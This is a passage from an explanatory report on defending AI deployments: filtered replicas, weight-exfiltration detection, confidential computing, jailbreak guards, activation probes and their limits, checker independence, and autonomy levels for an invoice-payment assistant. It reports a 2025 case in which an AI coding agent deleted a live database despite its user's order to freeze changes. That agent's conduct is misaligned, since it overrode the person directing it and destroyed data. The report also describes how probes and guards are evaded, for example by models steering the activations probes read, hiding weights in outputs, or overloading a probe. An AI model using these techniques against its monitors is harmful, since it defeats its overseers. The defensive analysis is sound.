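Fragmentation gives a weaker guarantee than secret sharing. One of Shamir's pieces reveals nothing, whatever the secret is, but for a large file each piece is about as large as the file. A fragment is smaller but contains part of the file's actual contents. If the firm cut its mail archive carelessly, one fragment might contain a supplier's name and full account number. Whoever decides where to cut has to know which combinations of facts are sensitive.

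Some machine also has to reassemble the file before anyone can read it. In Deswarte's design the user's own workstation does this, so although scattering protects stored files, an intruder on that workstation can read whatever the user opens.

### Filtering what replicas send out

Yin and colleagues let some replicas read the data but make it hard for a corrupted one to send any of it out. They separate two jobs that earlier systems gave to the same machines. Agreement machines put incoming requests in order, and execution machines carry them out. Only the ordering needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f corrupted ones. Once the order is certain, a majority of honest execution machines is enough, so 2g + 1 of them can tolerate g corrupted ones. The agreement machines handle requests and replies only in encrypted form. To tolerate one corrupted machine in each group, the service therefore needs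 four agreement machines, which can't read the data, and three execution machines, which can.

In a conventional replicated service, the user's software receives every replica's reply and picks the answer that enough of them share. A corrupted replica can therefore send stolen records directly to an accomplice who poses as a user. Yin and colleagues place filters between the execution machines and the user. If at most g execution machines are corrupted, the filters pass a reply only when g + 1 of them have signed it, so at least one honest machine must have produced that reply.

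An attacker might corrupt the filters too, so the design arranges them in h + 1 rows of h + 1 filters, where h is the number of corrupted filters it should survive. With only h corrupted filters, at least one row is entirely uncorrupted, and everything that leaves has to pass through it. Every row also has at least one uncorrupted filter, so genuine replies can always get out.

Nine machines are enough to tolerate one corrupted machine in each group, because the four agreement machines can double as a row of filters. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of the nine. Data can leak if at least two execution machines are corrupted, or if one execution machine and at least one machine in each row of filters are corrupted. The chance of a leak is 4.4%, compared with 27.1% for three execution machines without filters. The calculation assumes that data can leave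 only through the filters, so it doesn't cover the theft of a disk.

The filters caused a moderate slowdown even on the computers of 2003, with a protected file server running 16% slower than BASE, an earlier replicated system without filters. A corrupted machine can still leak some information by influencing the timing and order of replies, or how often the system repeats them. The prototype ran the same software on all its machines, so the experiments tested the design's speed but not its resistance to a shared flaw.

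Applying the design to language models raises two difficulties. The first is that uncorrupted replicas must produce identical replies, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The voting version of the payment assistant avoids this because each model returns only a verdict. The second, more serious difficulty is that the filters pass anything an uncorrupted replica would send. If planted text gets every model to reveal a supplier's records in the same words, all the replicas sign the same reply and the filters let it through.

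### Flaws that operating systems share

These designs fail if one flaw lets an attacker into most of the machines at once. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) investigated how often different operating systems have the same flaw. They classified by hand 2,270 flaws in 11 systems, using reports from 1994 to 2011 in the US government's vulnerability database. They then counted the flaws each pair of systems shared, both for a server with all its usual software and for a locked-away server with no extra applications, which an attacker could reach only over the network.

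| Pair of systems | Flaws in each, all software | Shared, all software | Shared, locked-away server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

Systems from the same family share many flaws because they share code, while systems from different families share very few. Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past flaw reports help in choosing a good set of systems. They picked sets of four using reports up to 2009, then checked them against reports from 2010 and 2011. On locked-away servers, the chosen systems shared no flaws in those two years.

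They most often selected the combination of OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows Server 2003. Adding up their figures for locked-away servers gives at least 324 different flaws in the four systems over the whole period, of which at most 12 affected more than one system. A saboteur who wanted to corrupt two replicas with a single flaw therefore had at most 12 to choose from, but a spy could breach confidentiality through any one replica and had more than 300. The spy would have had 138 if every machine had run Windows Server 2003, and 28 if every machine had run Debian.

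These counts cover reported flaws, not successful attacks. The database doesn't show whether anyone could exploit a given flaw, and its list of affected systems may be incomplete. Researchers look harder at popular systems, so a system with few reports may just have had less attention. Garcia and colleagues call their results encouraging but not definitive. The reports are also old, and today's systems may share more or less code than the ones studied.

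### Cheaper variety from language models

A firm can choose among existing operating systems, but it has to pay to develop different versions of its own software. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, cite one fault-tolerant system in which diversity raised the cost of development, from functional specification to final testing, by between 42% and 71%.

Language models can reduce this cost. In *PATCHYBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) had several models rewrite the software that keeps replicas in agreement, one function at a time. They kept a new version only if it compiled, passed the tests, worked alongside unmodified replicas, was not a near copy of the original and produced different machine code. For one of the three programs tested, 6.5% of attempts by freely available models and 19.4% of attempts by a commercial model met all these conditions. Each success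 cost less than ten cents. Two rounds of rewriting replaced up to 65% of a program's code.

Stress tests then exposed seven faulty rewrites that had passed the earlier checks. Four of them were harmful only in combination with others. After removing all seven, Vogel and colleagues ran four fully rewritten replicas for 24 hours. The replicas handled about 3.3 billion requests without a fault and almost as fast as the original.

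Different code can still contain the same mistake, and Vogel and colleagues say they can't show that the faults are independent. The models read the original function before rewriting it, so they may keep its errors. In a small trial, the models removed three known bugs without any hint. In another case, a model detected a wrong number but left it in place because its instructions did not let it change how other code calls the function. The coding agents in the experiment by Ron and colleagues made the same geometric mistake even though they worked separately. Rewriting the code also doesn't improve confidentiality, because every version still handles the same data.

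### Why weights are harder to divide

Secret sharing works for model weights in storage. A developer can encrypt a backup, keep copies of the encrypted file in several places and split only the key. A thief who finds a forgotten backup then cannot use it without enough pieces of the key.

Running the model is harder, because the chips normally need the actual weights. Large models are split across many chips, but each chip holds a real part of the model, and the chips usually share a building, administrators and software. An intruder who can read one chip can probably read the others. The split also adds no redundancy, so if one chip in a set of eight fails, the model stops. Moving the chips to separate sites would slow the model down, because they exchange intermediate results for every token.

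Cryptographers do have methods for computing on secrets that no single machine can read, but they are slow. Some work on encrypted numbers, and others on pieces like those in Shamir's scheme. PUMA, a 2023 system that splits both the weights and the user's text among three machines, needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, or about 25 hours for a 300-token reply. An ordinary server produces tens of tokens a second with a model of that size, so newer methods would have to be thousands of times faster than PUMA to compete, and frontier models are much larger.

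Zero-knowledge proofs are a related technique, but their purpose is to let a provider prove that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the weights to the person checking. The provider's own machine still holds the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Meta's Llama 2.

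### Protected hardware

Confidential computing is much faster because the chip works on unencrypted numbers internally. The processor encrypts the contents of protected memory with a key that the machine's operator can't read. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the developer's key server releases the key to decrypt them only if a signed statement from the hardware shows that it has loaded the approved program. A dishonest administrator at a cloud company can switch the machine off, but should not be able to copy the model from its memory.

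The developer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved program. If that program has a flaw that lets outsiders read its memory, the encryption doesn't help, because the program holds the weights unencrypted. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside the scope of these protections. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a cloud company's remote staff than against someone who can open the server.

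### Checking answers for hidden weights

Someone who controls the server that runs a model might smuggle out the weights by hiding them in the model's answers. Limits on outgoing data help less against this, because the provider has to let answers leave. Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting such theft by recalculating the answers on a separate machine.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to choose among the tokens. If the server must use random numbers that the verifier knows, the choice is almost fully determined. The verifier runs the same model on the same request and looks for tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose. Anyone hiding data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, which risks detection.

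The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which occasionally changes a token. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much variation is normal, which limits how much data a thief can hide in it. On a model with 30 billion weights, with the false-alarm rate held below 1%, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry information undetected. If a provider sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

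RAND's tenfold allowance for a compressed or partial copy would cut the 200-day margin to 20 days, and sending out ten times as much text would then cut it to two. The method also can't detect a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, since the verifier's copy would do the same. The experiments covered models with 3 to 30 billion weights, so they don't show how well the method works on the largest ones. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), uses statistical tests that remain valid however long an operator keeps watching.

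Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it token by token, because the verifier already has the finished text and can process all of it in parallel. Comparing the verifier's results with the main server's output also reveals ordinary bugs in that server.

However, the verifier needs the weights, so this defence against theft creates another copy to steal. Keeping the verifier in the same weight enclave as the main model avoids opening a new site, but an administrator who can alter both machines can defeat the check. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want the verifier on isolated hardware with its own software. It doesn't have to be fast or communicate with users, and it needs to send out nothing but an alarm. An intruder in the verifier would have almost no way to get the weights out, and the verifier would still check any answers sent out by an intruder in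 the main server. Yin and colleagues likewise designed their filters so that no single corrupted machine can both read the secret and communicate freely with the outside.

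## Which checks add little that can be stolen or hijacked?

A verifier that recalculates a model's answers needs a full copy of that model's weights. Most checks need far less, and some can be made smaller still, as Anthropic did with its guards against jailbreaks. The first design added two language models to the one it guarded. A year later, a classifier that reuses the main model's calculations did most of the screening.

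### Two guards around Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first design, which Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. One guard reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that another model had written from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is allowed and forbidden. To change what the guards block, the company rewrites the list and retrains them.

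The guards in the prototype were retrained versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected, so anyone who stole one would probably have had much of a frontier model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which was too much for practical use.

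An improved version used guards based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the guards and 4.4% succeeded with them. The guards raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they provide little evidence about this version. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one universal jailbreak emerged in a bug bounty.

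Sharma and colleagues measured how much each guard helped against a sample of the attacks on the prototype. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against Claude's own training alone, 2% with the input guard added, and 0.5% with both guards. The second guard therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the first.

One report appeared to show a completely successful attack. Anthropic found that the output guard had correctly flagged the output, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user.

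### The successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the guards harder to fool while using less compute. The two original guards each checked one side of the conversation, but an answer can look harmless without the question. The team replaced them with a single guard that reads both sides, then added another in front of it that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the front guard is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations instead of its text.

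| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards, one for each side | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard for both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger guard. Anthropic estimates that the whole arrangement would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

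The evidence that the final system is cheaper is much better than the evidence that it is stronger. If it were only as strong as the version with two guard models in sequence, testers would find about 1.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. Even at the first system's rate, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. Some of the saving came from newer models and better software rather than the change of design.

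No universal jailbreak emerged in these tests, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found some in the version without a probe, with considerable effort. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, lists a later study that automatically found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers.

### How a probe reads a model

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, on its way to choosing the next token. It normally discards them afterwards. A simple probe uses them as follows:

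1. The main model processes a token, and each of its layers produces a list of several thousand activations.
2. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results.
3. It averages this total over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.
4. It converts the average into a score between 0 and 1.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the system stops the answer or sends the conversation to a larger guard.

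Suppose a model had only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights for them were 0.8, −0.4 and 1. The products add up to 2.5. The probe also adds a constant, say −1, which leaves z = 1.5. Ignoring the averaging, the score is

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹·⁵) ≈ 0.82

Developers find the probe's weights by running labelled conversations through the main model and adjusting the probe until its scores match the labels. The main model doesn't change. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the harm may begin only near the end, so Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty, even if the conversation later turned harmful.

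The probe adds few weights because the main model has already interpreted the text. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the main model has 27 billion weights and 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and a probe that reads all of these activations needs about 188,000 weights. For each token, the probe does about 377,000 arithmetic operations, while a small separate guard with four billion weights does about eight billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, which would be ten billion weights for a main model with 500 billion.

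A probe is easy to steal, but the thief can't get any scores out of it without the main model's activations. The probe that Reflection AI built for its 501-billion-weight model Beam has about 350,000 weights, which take up 700 kilobytes at two bytes each. A thief could copy that much out of RAND's example server in under two hours, even with the server's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. If the main model's weights are public, the thief can also produce the activations and practise against the probe as against any stolen guard.

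### What probes catch and miss

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflection AI's probe with language models that read the text. The probe detected 93.1% of the passages in which a user asked for help with a cyberattack or the model gave it. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, detected 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag no more than 5% of harmless conversations in an earlier sample.

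The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The difference is also small for whole conversations. The probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's main advantage is locating the harm within a conversation, which matters if the system needs to stop one action without ending the session. On standalone requests, the text-reading models did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

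Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had never faced the probe and so had no chance to adapt to it.

Google uses probes to protect its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes recognised requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as a language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The simplest design, trained on short texts, missed 99% of these requests when they appeared in very long texts. A redesigned probe missed 3%, also without training on long texts.

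The redesigned probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, missed 21%. When Flash judged the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain, the two together had a lower overall error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

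### What a probe gives up

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is fitted to the activations of one version of the model it checks, and that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes still work after routine updates. A developer therefore has to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, with every new version, while a separate guard that reads text can stay as it is.

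More importantly, a probe can only use information that the main model has already computed. This matters little for many jailbreaks, because the model's activations may mark a request as harmful even when the user gets it to answer. It matters more when the model misjudges its input. If the payment assistant classifies a false invoice as real, its activations may contain no sign of a problem, while a separate model might detect one.

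Probes are more independent of other guards than they are of the main model. On Anthropic's collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate guard's scores than two separate guards' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small guard also stopped more attacks than combining two guards. A probe can therefore work well alongside a guard that reads text, but be a poor substitute for a second opinion on the assistant's own work.

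The main model itself could also attack a probe. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have some influence over the activations that probes read.

A monitor may work nearly as well without the original activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons to a model to detect whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. Some add-ons read the original activations, and others read activations that the same model produced from an altered transcript, such as one with different formatting. Reading the original activations gave a small but consistent advantage of at most 0.014, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator could therefore replay transcripts on an isolated machine and lose little accuracy. But that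 machine would need its own copy of the weights, and avoiding another copy is one of the main reasons to use a probe.

A probe also adds code in a sensitive place, because it has to run inside or right beside the software that runs the main model and handles many users' requests at once. One design goal of *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, is that information must never leak from one request to another through a probe. Another is that a slow probe should lose data instead of delaying answers, unless the operator chooses otherwise. That default is sensible for a chatbot, but a firm that makes payments should change it, because an attacker who can overload the probe may otherwise get a payment through unchecked.

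### Five checks compared

The table compares five checks an operator could add to a main model. Entries marked M are based on measurement, and those marked R are based on reasoning.

| Check | What a thief gains | What a hijacker gains | Data that leaves the organisation | Likely independence | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The operator's limits and lists (R) | Nothing by planted text, but control of every rule by editing them (R) | None (R) | High (M) | Almost none (R) |
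| Activation probe | Little without the main model (R) | Code running beside the main model's weights (R) | Nothing extra (R) | Good beside a text guard (M), poor on the main model's own mistakes (R) | Up to 8% lower output (M) |
| Small guard on the operator's own machine | A copy to practise on (R) | Its verdicts and any other privileges (R) | None (R) | Partial (M) | About 24% for two guards that read everything (M) |
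| Second developer's model over an interface | An access key, or the data held by that developer (R) | Its verdicts (R) | Everything it checks (R) | Partial (M) | Up to the cost of the main model (R) |
| Full replica | The main model's weights, if kept at a new site (R) | Its verdicts and any privileges copied with it (R) | Nothing extra if the same host runs it (R) | Low (M) | About the cost of the main model (R) |

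Most of the measurements of independence come from the tests, described earlier, of rules and monitors for software agents and of programs written by language models. None of these tests involved invoices. The rating for rules is also the least certain, because the rules did much worse on actions their developers hadn't prepared for.

The overhead figure for a probe comes from Alfano and colleagues, who measured how much text Beam could produce with and without one. Output fell by up to 8% when the probe shared a chip with the model, and by 0.6% under the heaviest load when it had its own chip. The figure for two guards comes from Anthropic's first usable version. A guard that reads only what a probe has flagged adds far less overhead.

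The columns on thieves and hijackers are based entirely on reasoning, so they are the weakest part of the comparison. They also assume that the operator got the check from an honest source. Somebody might corrupt a guard's training data, and in April 2026 Anthropic published a study of when outside testing would miss a hidden flaw planted in a classifier this way.

### A wholesaler and a law firm

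Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler and a law firm both use the payment assistant. The wholesaler fears wrong payments most, because its mail is mostly orders and delivery notes. The law firm fears losing its clients' letters far more than paying a false invoice.

Both firms should start with the fixed rules described earlier, which tie every payment to an account number in the supplier records, and should also cap the amount of each payment. These rules add almost nothing that an attacker could steal or hijack. The firms can also have a quarantined model read the mail.

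The firms differ on what to add next. Suppose each firm still has a 4% chance per year of a £40,000 fraud with the rules in place. A second developer's model checks every invoice and halves that chance, which is about the reduction a second monitor achieved in Yang's test. This saves £800 a year on average. But sending invoices and the letters that come with them to another company adds a 1% chance per year of a leak.

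A leak would cost the wholesaler £10,000, so the added risk costs £100 a year and the second model is worth having if its fees are below £700. A leak would cost the law firm £400,000, so the added risk costs £4,000 a year, five times what the model saves. With these figures, the outside model stops being worthwhile once a leak would cost more than £80,000, which is twice the cost of a fraud.

The law firm could run a small guard on its own machine instead. If the guard stops only a quarter of the remaining frauds, it saves £400 a year, but adding a 0.05% chance of a leak would cost £200. The gain is small, and the firm loses it if the guard keeps a poorly protected copy of every letter.

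The small guard is the more practical choice for the law firm for now, although a probe would suit it better in principle because no additional model would read its letters. The firm can use a probe only if it runs the main model itself or its provider offers one, because a rented model's activations stay with the provider. The firm would also need examples to train the probe. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe was still improving at about a million labelled passages, whereas a law firm might have a few thousand old invoices, hardly any of them fraudulent.

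Neither firm should pay for a full replica as a check on fraud, because it would tend to approve the same false invoices as the original. The replica could still be useful as a spare.

### Testing whether a checker is independent

The wholesaler's choice depends on the second model catching about half of what the assistant gets wrong. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this when AI models write software, defend it and test it, and the same method works for invoices. It compares how often errors get past the checker with how often they would if the two models failed independently:

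ρ = share of all outputs that are wrong and pass the check ÷ (share that are wrong × checker's miss rate on errors from another source)

A value of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher value means they tend to fail together. Suppose the assistant processes 1,000 test invoices and gets 50 wrong, and the second model misses 15 of those errors. Office staff also write a separate set of faulty payment proposals, and the second model misses 10% of them. If the two failed independently, 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of all invoices would be wrong and pass the check. The observed rate is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, so ρ is 3.

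The firm needs the errors from another source. If it tested the second model only on the assistant's errors, it would find a miss rate of 30% but couldn't tell whether the model was a poor checker in general or shared the assistant's blind spots. Fifty errors also give only a rough estimate of ρ, which could plausibly lie between about 1.9 and 4.4 even if the 10% figure were exact.

Ghanem recommends reporting a separate figure for each kind of error, measuring again whenever either model changes, and keeping the test set secret so that attackers can't prepare for it. As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's control experiment, a high figure doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. ρ will also exceed 1 if the errors staff invent are easier to spot than the assistant's real ones, in which case changing supplier might not help.

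Ghanem considers a supplier's name weak evidence of independence, because two suppliers may train on the same public text, start from the same base model and use the same tests. Ghanem prefers fixed programs and mathematical proofs where they can do the job, because their definition of an error doesn't come from the same data. Even these check only against a written requirement. If the wholesaler's limit is too high, every check will approve an excessive payment that stays below it, so a named person has to be responsible for the rules.

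The proposal includes no new experiments. Ghanem presents its main claims as hypotheses and explains what results would refute each one. One hypothesis is that a model and a checker of the same origin will have a ρ above 1 for security flaws. Nobody has yet tested whether models that write, defend and test the same software all fail together.

### How much to let the models do alone

Ghanem doesn't want a person to approve everything, because overloaded reviewers stop checking and some attacks move too fast for anyone to review the response. The proposal instead sets five levels of autonomy:

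| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person does the work |
| 1 | The machine advises and a person decides |
| 2 | The machine acts after a person approves each action |
| 3 | The machine acts within limits set in advance, and a person can stop it |
| 4 | The machine acts alone |

The highest level allowed depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly the decision is needed, whether an independent check exists, and whether an outsider can influence the inputs. Ghanem considers the ability to undo an action the most important factor. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite its user's order to freeze changes, but the company recovered the data from a backup.

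Under these rules, the wholesaler's payments would normally be at level 2, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse and an invoice can wait for a person to approve it. This is manageable at four invoices a day, but with several hundred, people would soon approve them without properly checking them.

The wholesaler could instead queue small payments to known suppliers until the evening, when the program sends them to the bank. Until then anyone in the office can cancel them, so a mistake would be easy to undo, and it would do little harm. The fixed rules also provide an independent check. Outsiders still write the invoices, which rules out level 4, but level 3 becomes acceptable if somebody inspects a sample of the queue each day.

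A change to a supplier's account number belongs at level 1. It can do serious harm, it often begins with a message from outside, and no program in the office can verify the request. The assistant may flag a new number on an invoice, but the person who phones the supplier decides. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because people who read its answer first tend to adopt its assumptions.
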